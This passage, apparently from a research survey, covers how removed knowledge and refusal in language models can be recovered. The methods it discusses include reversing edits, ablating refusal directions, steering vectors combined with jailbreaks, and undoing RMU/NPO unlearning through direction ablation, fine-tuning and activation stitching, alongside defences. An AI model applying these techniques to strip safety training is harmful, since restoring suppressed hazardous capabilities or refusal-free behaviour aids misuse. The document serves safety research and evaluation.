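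Their method, which involves no training, writes the edited matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so they expected to find the edit among the largest components. They deleted the largest few and checked whether the old answer came back.

One study tried to reverse 310 edits, each in a separate copy of the model, and counted how often the next word matched the one the original model would have produced. The best match rates across a range of settings were 94% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. Someone who couldn't check against the original model to choose the settings would probably do a little worse. The main results cover only one type of edit, which changes a single matrix in a very simple way.

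The reversal removed the new answer more often than it restored the old one. Afterward, GPT-J still gave the new answer in about 2% of cases and gave the original answer in 80%. One edit made GPT-2 XL place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and the reversal restored Athens. In another case, the model originally placed a certain highway in Georgia. An edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and the reversal changed it to Mexico.

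Youssef and colleagues also recovered the answer an edit had inserted, using only the edited weight matrix. They trained part of the model on 600 such matrices to predict the answer. It was right at least 88% of the time on other edits, and at least 85% of the time on kinds of fact it hadn't seen in training.

Deleting the largest components undoes every edit in the matrix, including any that the owner wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026) attempts to avoid this by weakening only chosen parts of the pattern. In a test that aimed to reverse 50 of 100 edits in GPT-2 XL, deleting the largest components preserved the model's answers on only 21% of the other 50. The selective method preserved 74% and restored the original answer for 96% of the facts it targeted.

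The method did less well on Llama 3 when the edits were spread over several layers, preserving 55% and restoring 59%. It also needs a list of the facts to reverse, though not the original answers. Because its target is the result of wholesale deletion, it is unlikely to recover much that wholesale deletion does not.

An edit can override a model's answer while leaving much of the old one in the weights, so a developer who edited in a harmless answer to hide a dangerous fact might have hidden it poorly. These results don't justify expecting the same when a whole field of knowledge is removed, because the edits make strong, concentrated changes to a few matrices, whereas unlearning usually makes many small changes throughout the model.

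### What two checkpoints reveal

Someone with checkpoints from before and after a removal already has the capability in the older one. The newer checkpoint helps if they want to find out what the developer removed, or if the older model has the capability only weakly.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tried to reconstruct deleted images by comparing an image classifier's weights before and after unlearning. In their main test, the developer makes the model forget one picture with a single gradient step, so the difference between the two sets of weights is roughly the gradient for that picture. They searched for an image whose gradient pointed in the same direction, and the object in the result was often recognisable.

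Reconstruction mostly failed when the developer had retrained the model without the picture, because training involves chance and the retrained weights also differ for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Some objects were recognisable in an extreme case where the fine-tuning set had only eight pictures. Deleting many pictures at once also made reconstruction harder. When the developer removed 128 with one gradient step, Hu and colleagues could still make out a few.

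Finding out which category the deleted pictures belonged to was easier and didn't require the weights. Hu and colleagues sent the same prepared inputs to both models and looked for the category in which confidence had fallen most. When the developer had retrained the model without any of a category's pictures, this method identified the right category in nine cases out of ten. When the developer had removed only a tenth of the category's pictures, it was right in three cases out of ten after retraining and nine out of ten after a gradient step.

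Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that a pair of language models can leak deleted text even after retraining. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset, then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the dataset with a tenth removed. This is *exact unlearning*, which meets the strict definition. They gave the models the first half of each deleted passage, or the question for TOFU, and checked whether the output matched the rest word for word.

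Their method compares the two models' predictions for each next word. Suppose the old model gives a certain surname a probability of 10% and a common word 30%, while the new model gives the surname 1% and the common word still 30%. The old model alone would choose the common word. But the surname's probability has fallen tenfold, which suggests that it appeared in the deleted text. The method raises the probability of words with such drops, so it may choose the surname.

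| Deleted text | Model | Exact matches, new model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

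The new model alone reproduced almost none of the text, as expected after exact unlearning. Using it together with the old model produced more exact matches than the old model alone in every row, and more than twice as many in two rows. The improvement was smaller when the old model had trained on the text for longer, because it could already reproduce more of the text by itself. The biology papers come from a collection released with WMDP, but they cover general biology. The experiment therefore shows that a pair of models can recover memorised passages, but it doesn't test whether they can restore a hazardous skill.

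An attacker may not need the old checkpoint if they saved its output probabilities for the passages they were interested in, since they could later compare those with the new model's. Contrasting a base model with its safety-trained version can likewise reverse the effect of the safety training, a technique called *emulated disalignment*.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. First, they added unrelated text to the retraining data to make the difference between the models less informative, but adding ten times as much text as had been deleted reduced the leak only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better. But with enough noise that the second model gave the attacker almost no advantage, the retrained model was barely better on the data it was supposed to keep than it had been before any fine-tuning.

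## Experiments on steering directions and refusal removal

A direction in a model's activations is typically a few thousand numbers, which is much smaller than a change to all of the model's weights. Researchers have tested directions mostly on behaviour, especially refusal. The experiments show that one direction can switch refusal on or off, and that refusal can also return in a way that doesn't involve that direction.

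### How researchers find a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by running a model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and recording the activations at the same point each time. They average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one, and dividing it by its length gives the direction.

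Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 3) and (5, 1), and two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). The second number varies between prompts but has the same average in both sets, so it cancels out.

Adding the vector (4, 0) raises a harmless request's first number from 1 to 5, the usual level for harmful requests. Ablation sets that number to 0 for every request. The same vector can therefore induce refusal or suppress it.

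Arditi and colleagues estimated each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They could switch refusal on or off in all 13 models they tested, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights.

Other abilities barely changed. After ablation, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU instead of 79.9, and 90.8 instead of 91.2 on a set of school mathematics problems. But scores consistently dropped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics these models refuse to discuss.

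They also admit that they don't know what the direction represents. It might track "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. There, a model could still register a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed its refusal. An ablated model may therefore keep much of what it needs to refuse again.

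### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by training them instead of comparing averages. They found *cones*, sets of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular ones in positive amounts, in which every direction controls refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

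Perpendicular directions do not necessarily correspond to separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They then looked for directions where ablating one leaves the others unchanged in every layer. They found several that controlled refusal, though each additional one had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than ablating the standard direction.

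In October 2026, Wang and colleagues studied how many steering directions are needed for reliable control. They kept adding directions until more brought no improvement. In both models they tested, one direction was enough to control the refusal of harmful requests, and directions constructed in different ways worked about equally well. This is compatible with the cones, because refusal can occupy several dimensions even if many single directions are each enough to control it.

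Refusal was much harder to control in other contexts. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions couldn't reliably suppress the refusals. Ablation had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen2.5 3B incoherent. The direction that worked for harmful requests also had little effect on these refusals.

An older result may be an example of the same thing. Llama 2 models come with a default *system prompt*, instructions placed before the conversation, which includes safety guidelines. The ablated 7B model complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests with that prompt and 79.9% without it. Perhaps the written guidelines produced a kind of refusal that the ablation did not remove, although Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's wording explains the whole difference.

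*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all 11 kinds, with extra features that shape the style of each.

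Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found a similar common core when they traced how steering spreads through a model. They obtained refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But they acted through largely the same internal connections, with an overlap of about 90% or more. Roughly a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect.

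Someone who has lost the original direction can therefore probably estimate a substitute from any copy of the model that still refuses. The substitute can turn refusal on or off for all requests at once, but it cannot restore the original model's pattern of refusing some requests and answering others.

### Refusal returns while the edit stays

Further training may be able to restore refusal. In a 2026 EMNLP conference study, Glass and colleagues built refusal ablation into the weights of five chat models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used full ablation for the three Llama models and partial ablation for the other two. They then gave each ablated model one of two kinds of ordinary training, neither designed to restore refusal.

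One training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of these examples were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own answers and a separate reward model scores them. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After ablation | After ablation and supervised fine-tuning | After ablation and reinforcement learning |
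|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored an average of 69% of the refusal that ablation had removed, ranging from 44% in Llama 3 8B to slightly over 100% in SOLAR. Reinforcement learning restored only about 2%.

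Training returned very little of the deleted component to the weights, even when it restored refusal. Glass and colleagues measured an average recovery of 0.4% in the edited matrices across all 20 training runs, which included a second kind of edit. The average was 1.0% in the runs where supervised fine-tuning restored refusal, and no run reached 2%. Runs with more behavioural recovery did not show significantly more recovery in the weights.

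Training changed the weights along the ablated direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions. But the changes barely resembled the pattern that ablation had deleted (the average cosine similarity was 0.071), so they didn't restore it.

Behaviour can return in this way if harmful and harmless requests still differ along other directions after the ablation. Training can then adjust later layers to refuse based on one of those differences, without restoring the deleted component.

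Glass and colleagues think something like this happened, but they did not identify the new route. They expect that steering along the old direction would no longer control the recovered refusal, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, someone who wanted to remove refusal again would have to estimate a new direction. Checking that an edit is still in the weights doesn't show how the model behaves, which has to be tested separately.

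It is also unclear how much of this was recovery and how much was new learning. The same fine-tuning raised refusal in the unablated models from 0.90 to 0.94 on average, and from 0.60 to 0.79 in SOLAR, so the data itself encourages refusal. As with relearning, the fairest comparison would be with a model that had never learned to refuse.

The large gap between the two kinds of training is weak evidence about the methods themselves, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them. The datasets and the length of training differed (1,024 steps against about 420). Supervised fine-tuning gave the model finished refusals to copy, whereas reinforcement learning gave it only prompts, so it had to produce a refusal itself before the reward model could score it highly. A model that refuses 6% of harmful requests would seldom produce one. A fair comparison would have to use the same data and the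 same strength of training signal.

Glass and colleagues think an edit fades to the extent that training opposes it. To test this, they amplified a direction for brevity, which cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens (words or pieces of words). The supervised data contained little that opposed short answers, and after fine-tuning the average rose only to 68.6. This mostly supports their explanation, but SOLAR's answers still returned to their original length, so the training data can't be the only factor.

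These results suggest that ordinary training with a few refusals mixed in may be enough to make an ablated model refuse again, without the refusal direction, the values deleted from the weights or the original checkpoint.

### Vectors for other traits can change refusal

Steering vectors can also affect refusal unintentionally. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On plain requests, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

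A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect. For example, steering models towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. The overlap between the trait's vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. With one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in every model except the smallest, where it explained almost none.

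However, removing the overlapping part from the vectors typically reduced their effect on safety by only 15–25%. Li and colleagues propose that the vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, as the research on cones would suggest, or that later layers may recreate the removed part.

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci tried to isolate the harmful part of each vector. They used training to search for a direction whose removal from the vector would restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the intended trait, and not cause refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over three traits and seven test conditions, most of them jailbreaks.

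| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. They also worked against jailbreaks that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from a part of the vector that contributes little to the trait.

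Reversing a steering vector does not reliably reverse its side effects. In the Qwen models, positive steering caused most of the loss of safety, and negative steering often made the models safer. In Llama, steering in either direction could make the model less safe. At the highest strength, the rate of unsafe answers under one jailbreak rose by 30 points with positive steering and 24 points with negative steering. Using a vector to suppress a trait, or reversing it to restore the trait, may therefore also weaken refusal.

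### Training refusal to resist ablation

If refusal depends heavily on one direction, developers might make it harder to remove by spreading it over more directions. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) attributes this dependence to the way refusals begin. During training, each example pushes the activations towards the first word of the desired answer, so if nearly all refusals start with "I'm sorry", nearly all the examples push the same way.

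Labunets measures the spread with the *stable rank*, roughly the number of main directions in a set of vectors. For the first words of the training refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if sixteen first words are equally common. In the model's activations, the differences between harmful requests and the average harmless one had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

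To test the idea, Labunets taught copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned from refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied first words had a higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal behavior when Labunets ablated a single direction.

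This change is easy, but the evidence comes from one very small model, and Labunets did not try ablating several directions at once. Labunets also doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

Other defences train the model to withstand the attack. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses a popular name for refusal ablation, lists several earlier results. Training Llama 3 8B to keep refusing while its refusal direction was ablated cut the success of such attacks from 53% to 10%. Another method deleted the direction at random during training, so that the model learned to rebuild its refusal, and reduced attack success by about 95%. A third taught models to give longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more words. Ablation then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

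*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give a model several refusal mechanisms, any one of which is enough for it to refuse. The method finds a direction that controls refusal, blocks it, and trains the model until it refuses without that direction. It then finds the new direction, blocks both, and repeats.

Glass and colleagues' fine-tuning may have accidentally done what these methods are designed to do. The methods protect against attacks that estimate and delete a direction, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* notes that they may become less useful if removal tools stop relying on that step. Anyone who has the weights can still fine-tune a model to stop refusing.

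### From refusal to knowledge

Refusal is a single choice that a model makes in much the same way for very different requests, so one steering vector can change it everywhere. Knowledge consists of many different answers, and a vector that pushes a model towards "Paris" gives the right capital for France but the wrong one for every other country. The success of refusal steering therefore does not show that dangerous knowledge has a direction that someone could add back after a developer had removed it.

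A fixed vector could help if the answers were already in the model. Later layers combine the vector with the question, so the same vector can bring out different answers to different questions. The knowledge must come from the weights, because a vector of a few thousand numbers can store little of a whole field.

The best evidence that a vector can bring out a skill comes from math tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors without changing the model's existing weights. For nearly all combinations of model and dataset, the vectors improved scores about as much as reinforcement learning on all the weights. Where they fell short, adding a small LoRA module usually closed the gap.

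The paper interprets this on the working assumption that a vector can amplify features a model already has but cannot create new ones. On that view, the models could already solve many of the problems, and the vectors got them to do so more often. The results fit the assumption but do not prove it. If the assumption is correct, a vector might restore a capability a developer had suppressed, but not one that had been erased.

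The refusal experiments can't show which of these has happened to a given piece of knowledge. Arditi and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely changed after ablation, which shows that it did little damage. But ordinary exam questions rarely trigger refusal, so the scores provide no evidence about hidden knowledge.

Steering directions don't control every tendency reliably, either. Wang and colleagues' five directions failed on instructed refusal. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors taken from prompts about writing style lost much of their effect when the model was summarising text or writing emails. A survey, *From Weights to Activations* (2026), describes steering as specific, efficient and reversible, but says it often has weaker guarantees across the full range of inputs.

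A convincing test of a knowledge direction would apply one fixed vector to many questions with different answers, and would include a model that had never learned the material. If the vector raised scores only in the model that had once known the answers, the knowledge must have survived the removal. Xiang and colleagues provide evidence of this kind, having used a direction from a separate round of unlearning to recover facts about invented people.

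## Experiments that undo unlearning with a direction taken from the edit

Unlearning changes a model's weights, which also changes its activations. If the activations change in a similar way for every question the model is meant to forget, one direction may capture much of the change, and subtracting or ablating that direction may bring answers back. Researchers have tried this on most of the main unlearning methods, which train models in quite different ways.

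### How the main methods train a model

Gradient ascent lowers the probability that the model gives to each answer in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone quickly wrecks the model. On the TOFU benchmark, general performance fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

They attribute the problem to the size of the training steps. In a simple classifier, each step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. The factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the steps are largest for answers the model has already stopped giving. The loss also has no lower limit, so training never converges.

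Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. NPO minimises

(2/β) × the average of log(1 + r^β)

Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If the reference is the starting model, r and the multiplier both start at 1. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO was the first method to get reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU, while earlier methods had difficulty forgetting a tenth.

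*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and developers use it widely for chat models. For unlearning, the worse answer is the true one and the better answer is some version of "I don't know". The loss is

−(1/β) × the average of log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋)

Here r₊ is the ratio r for the "I don't know" answer, r₋ is the ratio for the true answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely, relative to the reference copy, to answer "I don't know" rather than give the true answer. NPO works the same way but leaves out the preferred answer, so it trains the model away from the true answer without training it to give a replacement.

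*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), from Li and colleagues, trains the activations at one layer and pays no attention to the answers. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and a large number c. If a is the original model's activation on some text and a′ is the activation of the model in training, RMU minimises

‖a′ − c·u‖² on the forget set and ‖a′ − a‖² on the retain set

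The first term pushes every activation on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. Only a few neighbouring layers change.

The first version of the method had a more meaningful target. Li and colleagues ran the original model on prompts that described it as a novice or an expert in a hazardous subject, then pushed activations along the difference between the two cases. This version lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3.

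RMU teaches a model, among other things, when to scramble its activations, whereas manual steering adds the same vector on every input. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that steering with a concept vector, without any training, did not produce selective forgetting. As the steering strength increased, WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together.

### Why one direction might undo the training

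RMU changes the activations on a hazardous text by roughly c·u − a. The a term varies from text to text, but c·u is always the same and is much larger, so the average change points mostly along u. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing the activations without regard to which of their features carry the knowledge.

If RMU's training fully succeeded, all hazardous texts would produce the same activation at that layer, and deleting u would recover nothing. Recovery is possible only if training falls short, so that the model adds a large vector to an activation that still holds much of its original content.

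DPO might leave a common shift because it trains the model to give a similar reply to every forgotten question. Gradient ascent and NPO don't train toward a shared reply, but the forgotten questions are usually similar in subject and form, so these methods may well leave a common shift too.

Xiang and colleagues, who recovered facts about invented people with a direction from a separate round of unlearning, describe the change in the activation for question i as

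g + εᵢ

The first part, g, is the shift that all the questions share, and εᵢ is specific to each question. For most languages tested, g stayed about the same size from layer to layer, while εᵢ grew sharply near the output. Subtracting g leaves εᵢ, so recovery should be incomplete.

### Recovering facts about invented authors

Xiang and colleagues' study, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, was mainly about languages. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the facts to Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and used DPO to make the models forget 1% of the authors, which is two people and 40 questions. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the true one, and human checkers agreed with it 89% of the time. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on the forget set before unlearning and dropped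 90 points afterward.

Forgetting often spread between languages. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and only 11 in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Activations hardly changed in the early and middle layers. They changed mostly in later layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words. Xiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could still look up the facts but could no longer express them. They admit that similar activations don't prove that a model is retrieving the same facts.

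They then tried to cancel the suppression. They went back to the model that had not unlearned anything, made it unlearn other authors, and recorded how its activations changed on questions about those authors. They used other authors because a direction computed from the forgotten questions might have contained some of the answers. They averaged the changes to get one direction per layer, then subtracted these directions, over a run of consecutive layers, from the activations of the model that had forgotten the original two authors.

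This restored over half of the lost English score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. Directions computed from English questions also restored answers in the other four languages. Random vectors of the same size gave much smaller and less consistent gains.

The table shows the best recovery scores, in percent, from three further tests.

| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
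|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, direction from Chinese questions | 68 | 50 | 42 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Gemma, NPO | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

The results for gradient ascent and NPO suggest that a common shift doesn't depend on training the model to give a common reply.

All these figures are upper bounds. Xiang and colleagues wanted to measure the worst case, so they chose the subtraction strength that recovered the most on the forget set itself. An attacker who didn't know the answers couldn't choose it that way and would probably recover less. For Qwen, the random vectors used the strength chosen for the extracted direction, which may have put them at some disadvantage.

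Xiang and colleagues also caution that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently from facts taught by fine-tuning.

### Clearing RMU's junk

WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, and RMU is the unlearning method researchers have attacked most often on it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024), an informal note based on a few days' work, compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU version. On hazardous questions, the two models' activations were similar up to the layer that RMU targets, where they suddenly diverged and the RMU model's activations became much larger. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that the RMU model was adding a large amount of "junk" to its activations whenever a prompt involved a hazardous subject.

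They estimated one junk direction for biology and another for cybersecurity by averaging the difference between the two models' activations on hazardous prompts, then ablated both. The model mostly stopped writing gibberish. On WMDP it regained about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise reports that removing specific directions recovers most of what RMU takes away.

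The ablated model's coherent answers weren't always correct. When asked for one biological fact, the original model gave an answer, while the ablated model wrote fluently that no such thing was known. Arditi and Chughtai therefore think RMU adds junk to the activations and, at a deeper level, also causes some real loss of access to knowledge. RMU changes only what certain neurons write into the activations, so a neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text might now write junk instead, and deleting the junk would not bring back the useful contribution. They tried to test this idea directly, but the results were inconclusive.

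One of RMU's creators replied that their paper had mostly considered customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service, after which the developer could apply unlearning. Those customers have no access to the model's activations. Another commenter noted that the paper had acknowledged that people with full access could attack the method. The finding therefore matters mainly for open-weight models.

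### Six unlearned versions of Llama 3

In 2026 a researcher repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, using six public checkpoints that other groups had trained to forget the biology part of WMDP. Four of the checkpoints used RMU, NPO, GradDiff, and IDK-AP, one method each. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know. The other two used RMU and NPO with ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

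The first experiment tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer, in which case ablating the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. The test is meaningful only if the researcher can find a direction that controls refusal, and such a direction was found for only one checkpoint, RMU with ILU. There, ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP score didn't rise. The confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

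The other five checkpoints gave no usable result. Three were too incoherent to measure meaningfully, and in the plain RMU model the ablation only partly reduced refusal. The IDK-AP model complied with nearly all harmful requests before any ablation, even though the original Llama refused 98% of them. Training the model to say it doesn't know some biology had apparently removed its general tendency to refuse.

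The second test followed Arditi and Chughtai. The researcher averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts and ablated the resulting direction. For RMU, the biology score rose from 28.0 to 53.9, against 73.2 for the original model. The recovered share is

(53.9 − 28.0) ÷ (73.2 − 28.0) = 25.9 ÷ 45.2 = 57%

This is less than the 71% on Zephyr-7B but clearly the same effect. MMLU scores stayed flat, and random directions produced no significant recovery.

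The third test fine-tuned each checkpoint on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The table gives WMDP biology scores, with recovered shares in brackets. The starting scores come from the fine-tuning test and differ by up to 0.3 points from those in the ablation test.

| Method | After unlearning | After ablation | After fine-tuning on maths | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
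|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 (57%) | 69.5 (92%) | 62.5, 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.9 (61%) | 57.8 (61%) | 65.3, 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 (64%) | 49.3 (48%) | 54.6, 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed recovery | 44.3 (37%) | 54.7, 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 (19%) | 40.4 (14%) | 47.3, 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | No confirmed recovery | 54.1 (59%) | 24.9, 54.7 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics can hardly have taught the RMU model biology, so its recovery of 92% is good evidence that most of the knowledge was still there. ILU reduced what fine-tuning recovered but didn't protect RMU against ablation, so a defence against one method of recovery may not work against another.

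The GradDiff result should be read differently because unlearning had broken the model in general, and the fine-tuning repaired it. The model scored no better than chance on MMLU before the fine-tuning, and its score rose by 29.8 points afterward.

The figures for ablation also somewhat overstate how well it works, because they are the best results the researcher found. The researcher tried 16 settings for each of the four methods other than the two RMU versions.

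### Higher scores without sound answers

WMDP scores come from the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D, so a model can score well without being able to explain anything. The NPO model had the highest recovered share in the ablation test, at 64%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the input, so no one could learn biology from it.

The researcher therefore had the RMU models write out their reasoning on a sample of questions where ablation had changed the answer. In plain RMU, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases. In another 23%, the model picked the right letter but its reasoning didn't support the choice, and in the remaining 37% the reasoning was incoherent or contradicted the choice. For RMU with ILU, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 47% of cases.

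Multiplying the recovered share by these percentages would be too simple, because the reasoning was sound only 60–63% of the time even on questions that the models had answered correctly both before and after ablation. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. Much of the bad reasoning therefore came from general damage that unlearning had done to the models and ablation had not repaired. The samples were also small. Still, the rise from 28.0 to 53.9 probably overstates how much usable knowledge came back.

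Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar gap with a different attack. An automatically optimised prompt nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the model by its choice of letter, but barely helped when they scored it by the text of the options.

Scores can also make forgetting look more complete than it is. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was meant to forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model's reply still included "English", the answer it was supposed to forget.

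### Borrowing activations from the original model

A direction is only an average, so it can't restore what was specific to each question. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replaced the activations completely. They gave the same question to the original Zephyr-7B and to an unlearned version. At one layer, they overwrote the unlearned model's activations with the original's, then ran the unlearned model's remaining layers. This is equivalent to joining the original model's layers up to that point to the unlearned model's later layers.

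They applied this *activation stitching* to RMU, SimNPO (a simpler relative of NPO), and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM uses the model's own estimate of whether text belongs to the unwanted subject, and trains the model to make such text less likely. Like RMU, the ELM version changes only a few layers.

The original model scored 65.0% on the biology questions. In the last two columns of the table, the answer options were in a different order for the original model than for the unlearned model.

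| Unlearned model | Own score | Score after stitching | Picked the letter correct in the original model's version | Picked the letter correct in its own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 12.6% |
| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 12.0% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 11.0% |

Stitching restored almost the whole score, even though some of the edited layers in RMU and ELM still ran afterwards. But the last two columns show that the original model had already computed the answer, and the copied activations contained it. For example, when the right answer was B in the unlearned model's version of the question and D in the original's, the stitched model usually chose D.

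This kind of recovery shows that the later layers can still use an answer that reaches them. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge that it doesn't show the unlearned model kept the knowledge, since the donor may supply it. When they used only the donor's activations at the last few positions of the text, the RMU and ELM models' scores stayed at their unlearned levels.

They then dropped the donor and used only the unlearned model. They took the difference between its average activations on WMDP biology questions and on MMLU questions, and ablated that direction. On 891 other biology questions, RMU's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% and ELM's from 24.1% to 39.4%. Random vectors changed almost nothing, and MMLU scores didn't fall. If the original model scores about 65% on these questions too, the ablation recovered roughly 53% of the accuracy lost with RMU and 37% of that lost with ELM.

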